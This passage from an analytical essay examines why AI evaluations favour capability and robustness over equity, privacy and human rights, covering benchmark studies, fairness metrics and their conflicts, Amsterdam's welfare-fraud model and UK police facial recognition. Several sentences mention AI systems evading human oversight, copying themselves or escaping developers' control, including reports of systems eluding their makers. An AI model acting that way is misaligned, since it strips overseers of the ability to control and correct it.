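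The distinction between tests and controls is also unclear in places. For example, Buscemi and colleagues classify drift detection as a test, but the assessor has to confirm that mechanisms for monitoring changes in the data are in place, which seems more like a control. Reclassifying it as a control would leave robustness with four tests and three controls, still the highest share of tests among the seven requirements.

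### Evaluation frameworks in medicine

Medicine is a useful comparison because medical researchers have written many guidelines for evaluating AI. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, found 46 frameworks in searches up to February 2026. Most were guidelines on what to include when reporting a study. The reviewers scored each framework against ten ethical principles for AI from UNESCO.

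Five frameworks scored at least 80%, and four scored below 10%. The frameworks most often covered awareness and education (71.1%) and transparency and explainability (70%), and least often covered human oversight (24.4%). These percentages measure what the frameworks address on paper. A guideline can tell researchers to explain how their model works without requiring anyone to check whether a doctor understands the explanation.

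The frameworks covered technical matters no better than ethics. Two documents dealt only with ethics. Of the other 44, 14 (31.8%) named any measure of technical performance, such as the share of sick patients that a model identifies. Only five (11.4%) met the reviewers' standard for a complete evaluation, which requires data from outside the model's development and attention to how the study collected them. That standard partly concerns robustness, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. The frameworks therefore leave gaps in robustness as well as ethics.

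The percentages would probably be higher if López Medina and colleagues had defined "framework" more strictly. Their 46 documents include a simulation study of sample sizes and a review of dental schools' guidance on generative AI. The reviewers themselves say the dental review "does not create or validate an evaluation framework". Documents like these rarely need to name a performance measure or discuss human oversight, so including them lowers both the technical and the ethical percentages.

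### Is the gap specific to normative requirements?

Evaluators do test some normative matters, and sensitive content is the clearest example. Deciding what is offensive requires a judgement about how people ought to be treated, and the answer varies between cultures. Half of the release reports in Reuel and colleagues' study covered sensitive content, and outsiders had evaluated it more often than the other six kinds of impact combined.

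Some of the missing evaluations may also exist but be unpublished. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its own fairness results became available a year and a half later. A zero for a release report means that the developer disclosed nothing at that point, though it may still have run tests. This distinction makes little practical difference to an authority buying a system, since it cannot rely on results it has not seen. It matters for explaining the gap, because persuading a developer to publish a test is a different problem from inventing one.

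The comparison with robustness is harder, because most of these studies did not count robustness tests. Reuel and colleagues left robustness out of their seven categories, and the AI Act mapping compares available methods, not the tests people run. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Bench-2-CoP*. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to a list of capabilities and tendencies in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers use the list to assess whether a very powerful model could cause severe and widespread harm. On a sample of 597 questions, the language model's labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

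The benchmarks contained more questions on discriminatory bias (56,249) than on unreliable performance (36,258), but 96.4% of the bias questions came from a single benchmark, BBQ, which describes ambiguous situations to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The other benchmarks contained only about 2,000 bias questions. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, Prandi and colleagues also calculated each topic's share of the relevant questions within each benchmark and averaged the shares. By this measure, bias accounted for 17% and unreliable performance for 31%.

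Relying so heavily on one benchmark also limits what gets tested. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view, and Prandi and colleagues note that it leaves gaps where characteristics combine, such as race and gender. The benefits authority would learn little from a good BBQ score about how a model treats disabled women in group B. The code's list has no separate entry for privacy, so the count gives no figure for the questions that test for it.

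The questions on unreliable performance do not amount to robustness testing either. Many are difficult problems or exam questions from different subjects. None of the six benchmarks systematically checked whether a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly or when the model is asked again on another day.

Developers' public benchmark results cover capability more than robustness or fairness. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks that appeared in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five companies used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, while only OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ. Most of the others measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming, and none tests whether answers stay the same when someone rewords the question.

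Public benchmarks also have large gaps in safety. The six benchmarks contained no questions on whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. They had 31 questions on cyberattacks and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model with these capabilities might escape its developers' control or help somebody cause a disaster.

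Other evaluations partly make up for this. Prandi and colleagues point out that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published reports on such tests but excluded them because they dealt with subjects like biosecurity instead of social impacts. At least in the public reports, then, the specialised tests help with dangerous capabilities but do little for equity or privacy. This gap is a better reason to suspect that normative requirements are neglected than the benchmark counts alone.

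Newer test suites have filled some of the gaps. *Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues published in 2026, supplies the small changes to inputs that the six benchmarks lacked. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that Prandi and colleagues included as an example of a newer benchmark, has only eight questions on bias. The language model they used to label the questions assigned 1,852 to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but it assigned exactly the same number to hallucination. This suggests that it labelled the questions in bulk, so the apparent gain on harmful use deserves little weight.

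The fairness additions include MAPS, which compares 11 languages, and the two agent benchmarks that measure fairness alongside something else, one of which concerns judicial work. Rystrøm and colleagues already count all three in their 1.9%.

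## Explanations for the uneven coverage

Evaluators might neglect equity, privacy and human rights because nobody knows how to test them, because the people running the tests cannot tell how a system will be used, or because nobody rewards the work. Academic habits and government priorities may also play a part. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A law that requires tests will mostly produce paperwork if no good method exists, and funding more research will change little if methods exist but firms have no reason to use them.

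### No agreed right answer

Robustness testers can usually use the system's own earlier output as the test oracle, but nothing comparable exists for fair treatment. Suppose the benefits authority adopts the wide-net system, which delays 450 honest applicants. If these include 270 of the 7,600 honest applicants in group A and 180 of the 1,900 in group B, the false positive rates are 3.6% and 9.5%. A program can calculate both rates but cannot determine whether the difference is acceptable or whether these are the right rates to compare.

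Testers sometimes disagree about what they are measuring. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks and reports that bias and fairness have no stable ground truth, so a benchmark that promises to measure them creates a false sense of certainty. One of the studies, by Blodgett and colleagues, examined four fairness benchmarks for language technology and found that they left terms such as "stereotypes" and "offensive language" undefined. A model can score well on such a benchmark without anyone being able to explain what it did well.

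Still, the lack of an oracle better explains why verdicts are missing than why measurements are. The authority needs only labelled cases and arithmetic to calculate the 3.6% and 9.5% figures. It could publish both and let a regulator decide whether the gap is too wide.

### Context that developers do not see

The harm an error does depends on how the model is used. If a language model summarises documents slightly less accurately in one language, a tourist may barely notice, but a benefit applicant may lose a month's rent. The company that trained the model often does not know which of them will use it. Reuel and colleagues studied foundation models apart from any particular use, partly because evaluating a finished application takes knowledge that the base model's developer often lacks. They still considered bias tests on base models useful, because skewed associations there can indicate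 later problems.

Robustness also depends on context, but generic robustness tests remain useful because people make typing errors in almost every setting. The right to social protection is relevant only where a system affects someone's benefits, so a general-purpose test suite is unlikely to include it.

Missing context does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, organisations that build a system for one known purpose should do much better, but FRA found little sign of this in its interviews. Even providers of reading assessments for schoolchildren often overlooked the right to education.

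### What firms have reason to test

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about why they run social impact evaluations and what stops them. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Tests for sensitive content easily meet that condition. Another interviewee said that business customers worry about their reputation and that corporate risk management already covers toxic output, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputation. The interviewee who described the condition also said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. A third said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing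 on it to avoid looking bad.

Commercial incentives would also favour testing for robustness. If a system fails whenever somebody mistypes an address, the organisation that bought it can complain or switch to another seller. If the system delays an honest applicant's payment, she has no such choice because she is not the customer, and the seller may never hear from her.

Commercial motives don't fully explain the uneven coverage, because non-profit developers' release reports scored no better than companies'. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have less money, and another, from a non-profit, mentioned a lack of research staff. An interviewee from a company said that designing a new evaluation takes a lot of time.

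Ten interviews, with few if any participants from outside Europe and North America, cannot show how common these motives are. But the admissions are credible, because an employee has little to gain from falsely claiming that the company plays down bias.

### Benchmark culture

University researchers need publications rather than sales, and a higher score on a well-known benchmark is easy to publish. Eriksson and colleagues describe a competitive culture in which researchers treat AI development as a sport and have little incentive to evaluate their own models thoroughly. A dataset can become the standard more or less by accident. ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, became one in computer vision after a contest based on it was more successful than expected. Later researchers then have a reason to keep using the same dataset, since switching would make their results harder to compare.

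The values of the people who make benchmarks also affect what gets tested. Eriksson and colleagues quote research that found a preference for "efficiency at the expense of care" and "universality at the expense of contextuality". Hardly any other team could compete on a fairness test designed for one benefits office, so it does not suit a leaderboard the way a single score that applies to every model does.

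Benchmarks can therefore miss what users need. Blagec and colleagues, also included in the review, compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the clinical benchmarks available. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks that clinicians most urgently wanted help with. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that neglecting practical usefulness has let deeply biased and energy-hungry models top most leaderboards.

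Commercial priorities also affect academic research. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Many benchmarks come from companies and focus on tasks with high potential economic reward.

Eriksson and colleagues found their sources by starting with well-cited critical papers and following the citations. Their collection therefore consists of criticism by design and cannot show how typical the faults are.

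Benchmark culture also neglects robustness. Most benchmarks test a model once, under fixed conditions, and present the result as a general fact about the model. In an earlier study that Reuel also led, no more than ten of 24 leading language-model benchmarks ran repeated evaluations or reported whether differences were statistically significant. Benchmark culture explains why capability tests crowd out everything else, but it explains much less about why robustness gets more attention than equity.

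### The shift of public testing toward security

Governments could pay for the tests that companies and academics neglect. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

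How much changed is unclear. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair said it had concentrated on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *Fortune*, described the institute's earlier interest in societal risks as "a partial focus".

The AI Security Institute now lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. The list doesn't mention bias or fairness, but some of the work is still normative. The institute's research on human influence, for instance, examines how AI could reduce people's autonomy. *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement, shows that the institute was also recruiting an engineer for a team on societal impacts in June 2026.

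The US moved further. Its AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, which had encouraged outside research partners to look for discrimination in models' outputs. In early 2025 NIST removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" (Smith, 2025). That June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and did not mention fairness or bias between groups.

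The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST lists the same three risks for it. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which it reorganised into six task groups in May 2026. One task group has "bias" in its name, but NIST describes its subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The programme therefore still covers privacy to a small extent, but the description does not mention unequal treatment of different groups of people.

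The US government still makes normative demands of AI. Brookings reports that federal agencies may contract only with developers who ensure that their language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That requirement is no easier to test than fairness between groups, and people disagree at least as much about what it means. The government has also instructed NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. The current version, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision but still lists fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

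More attention to security does not necessarily mean more robustness testing, because some security tests measure a model's capability, such as whether it can help somebody make a chemical weapon. Trying to break through the model's safeguards does test robustness. The public also does not always see the results. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

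### Which explanations fit the record

Changes over time help distinguish between these explanations. The table averages Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores for release reports by year, weighted by the number of models, on the same scale of 0 to 3.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental impact | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
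| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Environmental reporting was once fairly common but then fell sharply. Developers still knew how to measure electricity use, so the difficulty of measurement cannot explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in incentives.

Other causes may have contributed. New developers entered the market, although reporting also declined between successive models from the same developer. Some cloud companies refuse to disclose where their data centres are, which makes a model's footprint harder to estimate, but developers using those companies could still report their hardware and energy use and received credit for doing so. Firms may also have wanted to hide from competitors how much computing power they used. This secrecy should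 also have reduced reporting on financial cost, but that score fell only from 0.65 in 2022 to 0.53 in 2024 by the same calculation.

Privacy scored low in every year, which Reuel and colleagues attribute to a lack of reliable methods. A constant fear of legal trouble would produce the same pattern, since a company that publishes evidence of leakage may be giving regulators a case against it. Outside researchers have less to fear from a bad result but rarely evaluate privacy either, which favours the methods explanation. However, they often lack access to the training data that some leakage tests require. Google's higher privacy scores also show that a developer can report something if it chooses to.

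Difficulty alone does not easily explain the uneven coverage, because evaluators often test for sensitive content even though cultures disagree about what is offensive. One interviewee said that sensitive content becomes easier to define and measure once the tester chooses a cultural background. Testers could similarly narrow the definition of bias by choosing a country and its discrimination law. Outsiders have also published hundreds of evaluations of bias or unequal performance, so methods exist, even if they are flawed. Companies' thin reporting on bias therefore looks more like a choice than an inability.

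The political shift came too late to have started the decline in bias reporting. The average score for bias had already dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before either government renamed its institute. The score was much higher in the third quarter of 2025, after both had renamed theirs, though few models came out in that quarter.

Political pressure may still discourage testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* reports that the House Judiciary Committee sent subpoenas to 15 technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. A firm might now worry that carefully documenting its bias tests would create material for investigators. That worry would affect companies' incentives, much as the interviewee who mentioned the political climate described.

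The scores leave out human rights. FRA's interviews suggest a simpler reason why human rights are tested less: many providers did not think of rights beyond privacy, data protection and non-discrimination.

### The case for dividing the labour

Some of the unevenness may be justified. Ten days after the UK institute changed its name, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, which left the institute free to study "the most serious risks posed by the technology".

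There is a good argument for this arrangement. A model that helps somebody spread a pathogen, or that escapes its developers' control, could kill large numbers of people before any court could act, and compensation could not undo the harm. The danger is not remote. ABC News reports that President Trump asked companies in September 2026 to police themselves after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Public benchmarks also barely cover such risks.

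Few organisations can test for these dangers, because the work requires access to unreleased models and close links with security agencies. Universities can study bias in public models without either. The UK institute has £66 million a year and CAISSI has $10 million, so each has to choose what to test, and it makes sense for them to prioritise tests that others cannot run.

The argument also rests on democratic accountability. Deciding how many honest people an authority may delay to catch one fraudster means deciding what citizens owe each other. The engineers who build the system are unelected, whereas voters can remove legislators, and courts hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. A company that builds its own idea of fairness into software used by hundreds of authorities imposes that idea on people who had no chance to object. A fairness score can make this worse by presenting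 a contested choice as a technical finding. On this view, engineers who test only robustness are respecting the limits of their role.

Engineers cannot avoid this choice. The authority's system needs a cut-off, and every cut-off produces some rate of wrongful flags in each group. Honest applicants in group B face a 9.5% chance of delay under the wide-net system, even if the engineers never calculate the rates. Choosing a metric also involves this choice, because the metric determines which errors anyone will notice. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that no benchmark is neutral, and quote the view that AI tests rest "on interwoven technical and normative decisions".

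Courts and regulators also depend on the evidence that engineers produce. An applicant knows that her own payment is late, but she cannot see that people in her group wait more often than others. Unless someone has compared how often each group waits, she has little evidence to bring to court. The EU's AI Act takes the form of product-safety law, and most providers assess themselves under it, so a regulator may not examine a system until after its release.

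These explanations support a different division of labour, in which engineers measure and publish how a system treats people, and bodies with a public mandate set the pass mark before release. The explanations do not entitle engineers to settle contested values, so those bodies would also need a say in what engineers measure, since that choice also favours some people over others.

A public institute can still reasonably prioritise severe risks and specialise in security if somebody else tests for bias. Kyle mentioned a government challenge that supports new ways of reducing bias, along with work on AI assurance. But neither he nor the US Department of Commerce named a body that would test leading models for bias before their release, as the institute does for security risks.

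## Equity: group differences, competing measures and the law

Whether the benefits authority's system is fair to groups A and B depends partly on which results the authority compares. Its engineers can make the comparison in an afternoon if they have labelled cases and know who belongs to each group. However, recording ethnicity or disability for this purpose creates a privacy problem.

Suppose that 400 applicants in group A (5%) and 200 in group B (10%) have committed fraud. (The earlier comparison of candidate systems assumed 500 in total.) The system catches 60% of the fraud in each group. It flags 800 people in group A, 560 of them wrongly, and 400 in group B, 280 of them wrongly. The table applies four common measures of fairness, each requiring a certain rate to be the same in both groups.

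| Measure | Rate that should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of fraud cases caught | 60% | 60% |
| Equal precision | Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 30% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of honest applicants flagged | 7.4% | 15.6% |

The authority can correctly argue that its 1,200 flags are equally accurate for both groups, because 30% of the flagged files in each group involve fraud. An honest applicant in group B can reply, also correctly, that the same flags make her twice as likely as an honest applicant in group A to have her payment delayed.

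The system also treats everyone equally in the sense that it applies one cut-off to every score. Equity requires considering people's starting points as well. A three-week delay may be a nuisance to an applicant with savings but cause one without savings to lose her home. If fewer people in group B have savings, that group would suffer more harm even if false positive rates were equal. The authority could reduce that harm by continuing to pay applicants while it investigates them, without changing any of the four measures.

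### Why the measures conflict

The rates depend on each other, so the authority can't set them independently. In a group of *n* applicants, let *p* be the base rate (the share who have committed fraud), TPR the true positive rate and PPV the precision, also known as the positive predictive value. The system catches TPR × *p* × *n* fraudsters. For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, which is about 2.3 when precision is 30%. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of honest applicants, (1 − *p*) × *n*, gives the false positive rate:

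FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the example, the second and third factors are the same for both groups. The first factor is 0.053 for group A and 0.111 for group B, so the false positive rate must be 2.1 times as high in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates would make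 the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also gave a high-risk rating to a larger share of black reoffenders than white ones.

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a system with equal precision across groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. If the authority brought group B's false positive rate down to 7.4% while keeping precision at 30%, it would catch only 28% of the group's fraud, or 57 cases instead of 120. It could instead lower the cut-off for group A until the false positive rates matched, but it would then wrongly flag about 1,180 honest people in group A, up from 560, without making anyone in group B better off.

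Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores that have no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated (they match the actual rates of fraud) in each group.
2. Honest people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Fraudsters have the same average score in both groups.

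A short calculation shows why the three conditions conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of fraudsters and *y* that of honest people. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups and the base rates are 5% and 10%, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, or perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it would still apply if caseworkers replaced the software.

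Neither theorem fixes the size of the gap. If the authority raised precision to 80% in both groups and still caught 60% of the fraud, the false positive rates would fall to 0.8% and 1.7%. Honest people in group B would still face 2.1 times the risk of a false positive that those in group A face, but the difference between the two rates would shrink from 8.2 percentage points to 0.9. An authority that cites the impossibility results to defend a wide gap should first show that it could not have built a more accurate system.

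### When the fraud records are skewed

All these calculations treat recorded fraud as actual fraud. Suppose 10% of applicants in each group commit fraud, but investigators have found all of it in group B and only half of it in group A. The records would then show the rates used above, 5% for group A and 10% for group B.

Group A would then contain 400 fraudsters whom the records list as honest. If the system flags 60% of them too, 240 of the 560 flags counted as wrong in group A are correct. The group's true precision is 60% and its true false positive rate is 4.4% (320 of 7,200 honest people), compared with 30% and 15.6% in group B. The authority would have reported equal precision even though its flags were twice as reliable for group A as for group B. Different base rates would also no longer explain the gap in false positive rates.

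Chouldechova raises the same problem with the COMPAS data, which cannot include crimes that nobody solved. US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch reoffenders more often in one group, comparing the groups' error rates may mislead.

Fixing this requires new data, not more analysis of the same records. The authority could investigate a random sample of applicants from each group, whatever their scores, without showing the investigators those scores. Five hundred people per group would be enough to estimate a fraud rate of about 10% to within 2.6 percentage points. But the authority would be investigating people it had no reason to suspect, most of them honest.

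### Testing by group and by combination of groups

Disaggregated testing means calculating results separately for each group instead of only overall. To distinguish a false positive rate of 7.4% from one of 15.6%, the authority needs about 230 honest applicants from each group. That sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Smaller gaps require far more data, such as about 2,200 people per group to distinguish 5% from 7%.

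Small samples make equity much harder to test when groups intersect. Splitting applicants by two ethnic groups, two sexes, disability and four age bands produces 32 subgroups, and some will be tiny. Suppose group B includes 100 disabled women, 90 of them honest. Even if the authority tests all of them and finds a false positive rate of 15.6%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 23%. The authority could combine several years of applications, but the system and the benefit rules may have changed over that time. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, because 32 comparisons at the usual 5% level will produce one or two significant differences by chance.

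Automated fairness testing generates artificial people to make up for a shortage of real ones. A tool switches the sex or ethnicity recorded on an application, as in a test of individual fairness. If the result changes, the tool searches for more failures among similar applications. Soremekun and colleagues found that, as of 2022, most such techniques handled one characteristic at a time and very few covered combinations such as race and gender. Few researchers had worked on how to tell when a system has had enough fairness testing.

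Formal fairness verification tries to prove that a model meets a fairness criterion. A solver treats the model as a set of equations and looks for two possible applicants who differ only in sex but get different results. If it proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee covers every possible application. A proof about false positive rates also needs a statistical description of the applicants, because those rates depend on who applies. If the real applicants differ from that description, the guarantee no longer applies. Soremekun and colleagues listed verification among the neglected areas of fairness research.

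Language models are harder to assess in this way. Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated* that some researchers have applied the classical measures to language models used for classification, while others have argued that language models cannot produce fair outcomes at all. An authority that wants to know how a model will summarise benefit claims should test it on claims, much as Gourabathina and colleagues tested models on patients' messages.

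### Why a metric does not settle a discrimination claim

Statistical "fairness" is not a legal term. Its nearest equivalent in EU law is non-discrimination, which Meding divides into direct and indirect forms. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. It does not require intent. The authority would risk direct discrimination if its system added points to the score of everyone in group B.

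Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group. An organisation can justify it by showing that it had a legitimate aim and used appropriate means. A gap between false positive rates of 15.6% and 7.4% may therefore be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. None of the four measures accounts for the organisation's aim or the alternatives it had. The Charter of Fundamental Rights likewise requires courts to balance rights case by case, and it sets no threshold at which a difference becomes discrimination.

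The law and the measures also differ on remedies and subgroups. Engineers can often narrow a gap by setting a different cut-off for each group, but two people with identical scores would then be treated differently because of their ethnicity, which looks like direct discrimination. Disabled women in group B may face a disadvantage that appears only when these characteristics are combined. Meding reports that it is still unsettled how far the European Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form, so these women could have good statistical evidence but an uncertain legal claim.

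Relying on metrics also invites abuse, since a developer can choose whichever metric makes the system look fair. The benefits authority could truthfully publish its equal precision and equal true positive rates and leave out the other two rows of the table.

Courts still depend on metrics as evidence, particularly when deciding whether a practice is justified. Suppose a second system catches 55% of the fraud in each group with a precision of 50%. It would find 330 cases instead of 360 and wrongly flag 330 people instead of 840. The false positive rate in group B would fall to 6.1%. These figures would make it hard for the authority to argue that it needed the first system to protect public money. Publishing all four measures, with the number of people behind each, would also make it harder to cite only the flattering ones.

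### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a system very like the one in the running example and tested it for bias more thoroughly than most. The city trained it on historical data and listed it in the Dutch public register of algorithms as Smart Check. The system used 15 data points to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation, and an employee then checked the applications it flagged.

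Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the code and had the city run their tests on the data. The journalists received only totals for each group and had to trust the city's figures, which the city could not fully reproduce. The first version of the model produced the following results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

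| Rate | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice made the problem look smaller, because non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by this measure, but 1.7 times as likely when only applicants who had done nothing wrong were counted.

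None of the 15 data points referred explicitly to gender, ethnicity or other protected characteristics. The model would therefore have passed any test that switched only those fields, and a formal proof would have confirmed the result. The disparity must have come from other information that differs between the groups.

To correct it, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

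The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the model that November.

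Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played some part, since the pilot lasted only three months. Whatever the cause, a fairness result on old data did not hold for new applicants, so the city had a robustness problem as well as an equity problem.

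Lighthouse Reports also overstates the theorems when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could have narrowed the gaps in both false positive rates and wrong flags.

The metrics could not show whether the city should have built the system at all. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Officials elsewhere had not tested their models for bias. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

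### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police compare images of unknown suspects, such as those from security cameras, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains the full results.

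The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. When a volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any match was false. The software can hide matches with similarity scores below a threshold, and the table shows the results as the laboratory lowered that threshold.

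| Threshold | Correct matches found, all groups | False matches, Black women | False matches, Black men | False matches, White women | False matches, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

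At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 0.1% estimate for White women is even less certain, because its standard error is as large as the estimate itself. Press reports that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women are therefore too precise, but the gap is clearly large.

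The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This test is easier to pass when groups are small. At 0.85, the software produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, and the laboratory judged such differences too small to be significant with its sample. A larger sample might have led to a different verdict.

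A false match puts at risk someone in the database who resembles the suspect. Most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the suspect, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. A fair algorithm would not correct an imbalance in those searches. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted its searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70 fell from 37% to 9%.

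Wilding and Boffey reported from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced potential matches had dropped from 56% to 14%.

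That drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of correct matches. Many of the lost matches may have been false, or the higher threshold may have removed a much larger share of correct matches with blurry camera images than with the volunteers' good photographs. The police could have found out which by checking a sample of the lost matches, and the answer would matter to any legal argument that the lower threshold was necessary.

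The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office does say that the software finds over 99% of correct matches at the operational setting. By the laboratory's figures, the software doesn't reach that rate at thresholds of 0.85 and above, so the police probably use a threshold of around 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are significant. The Home Office describes the same findings as showing bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

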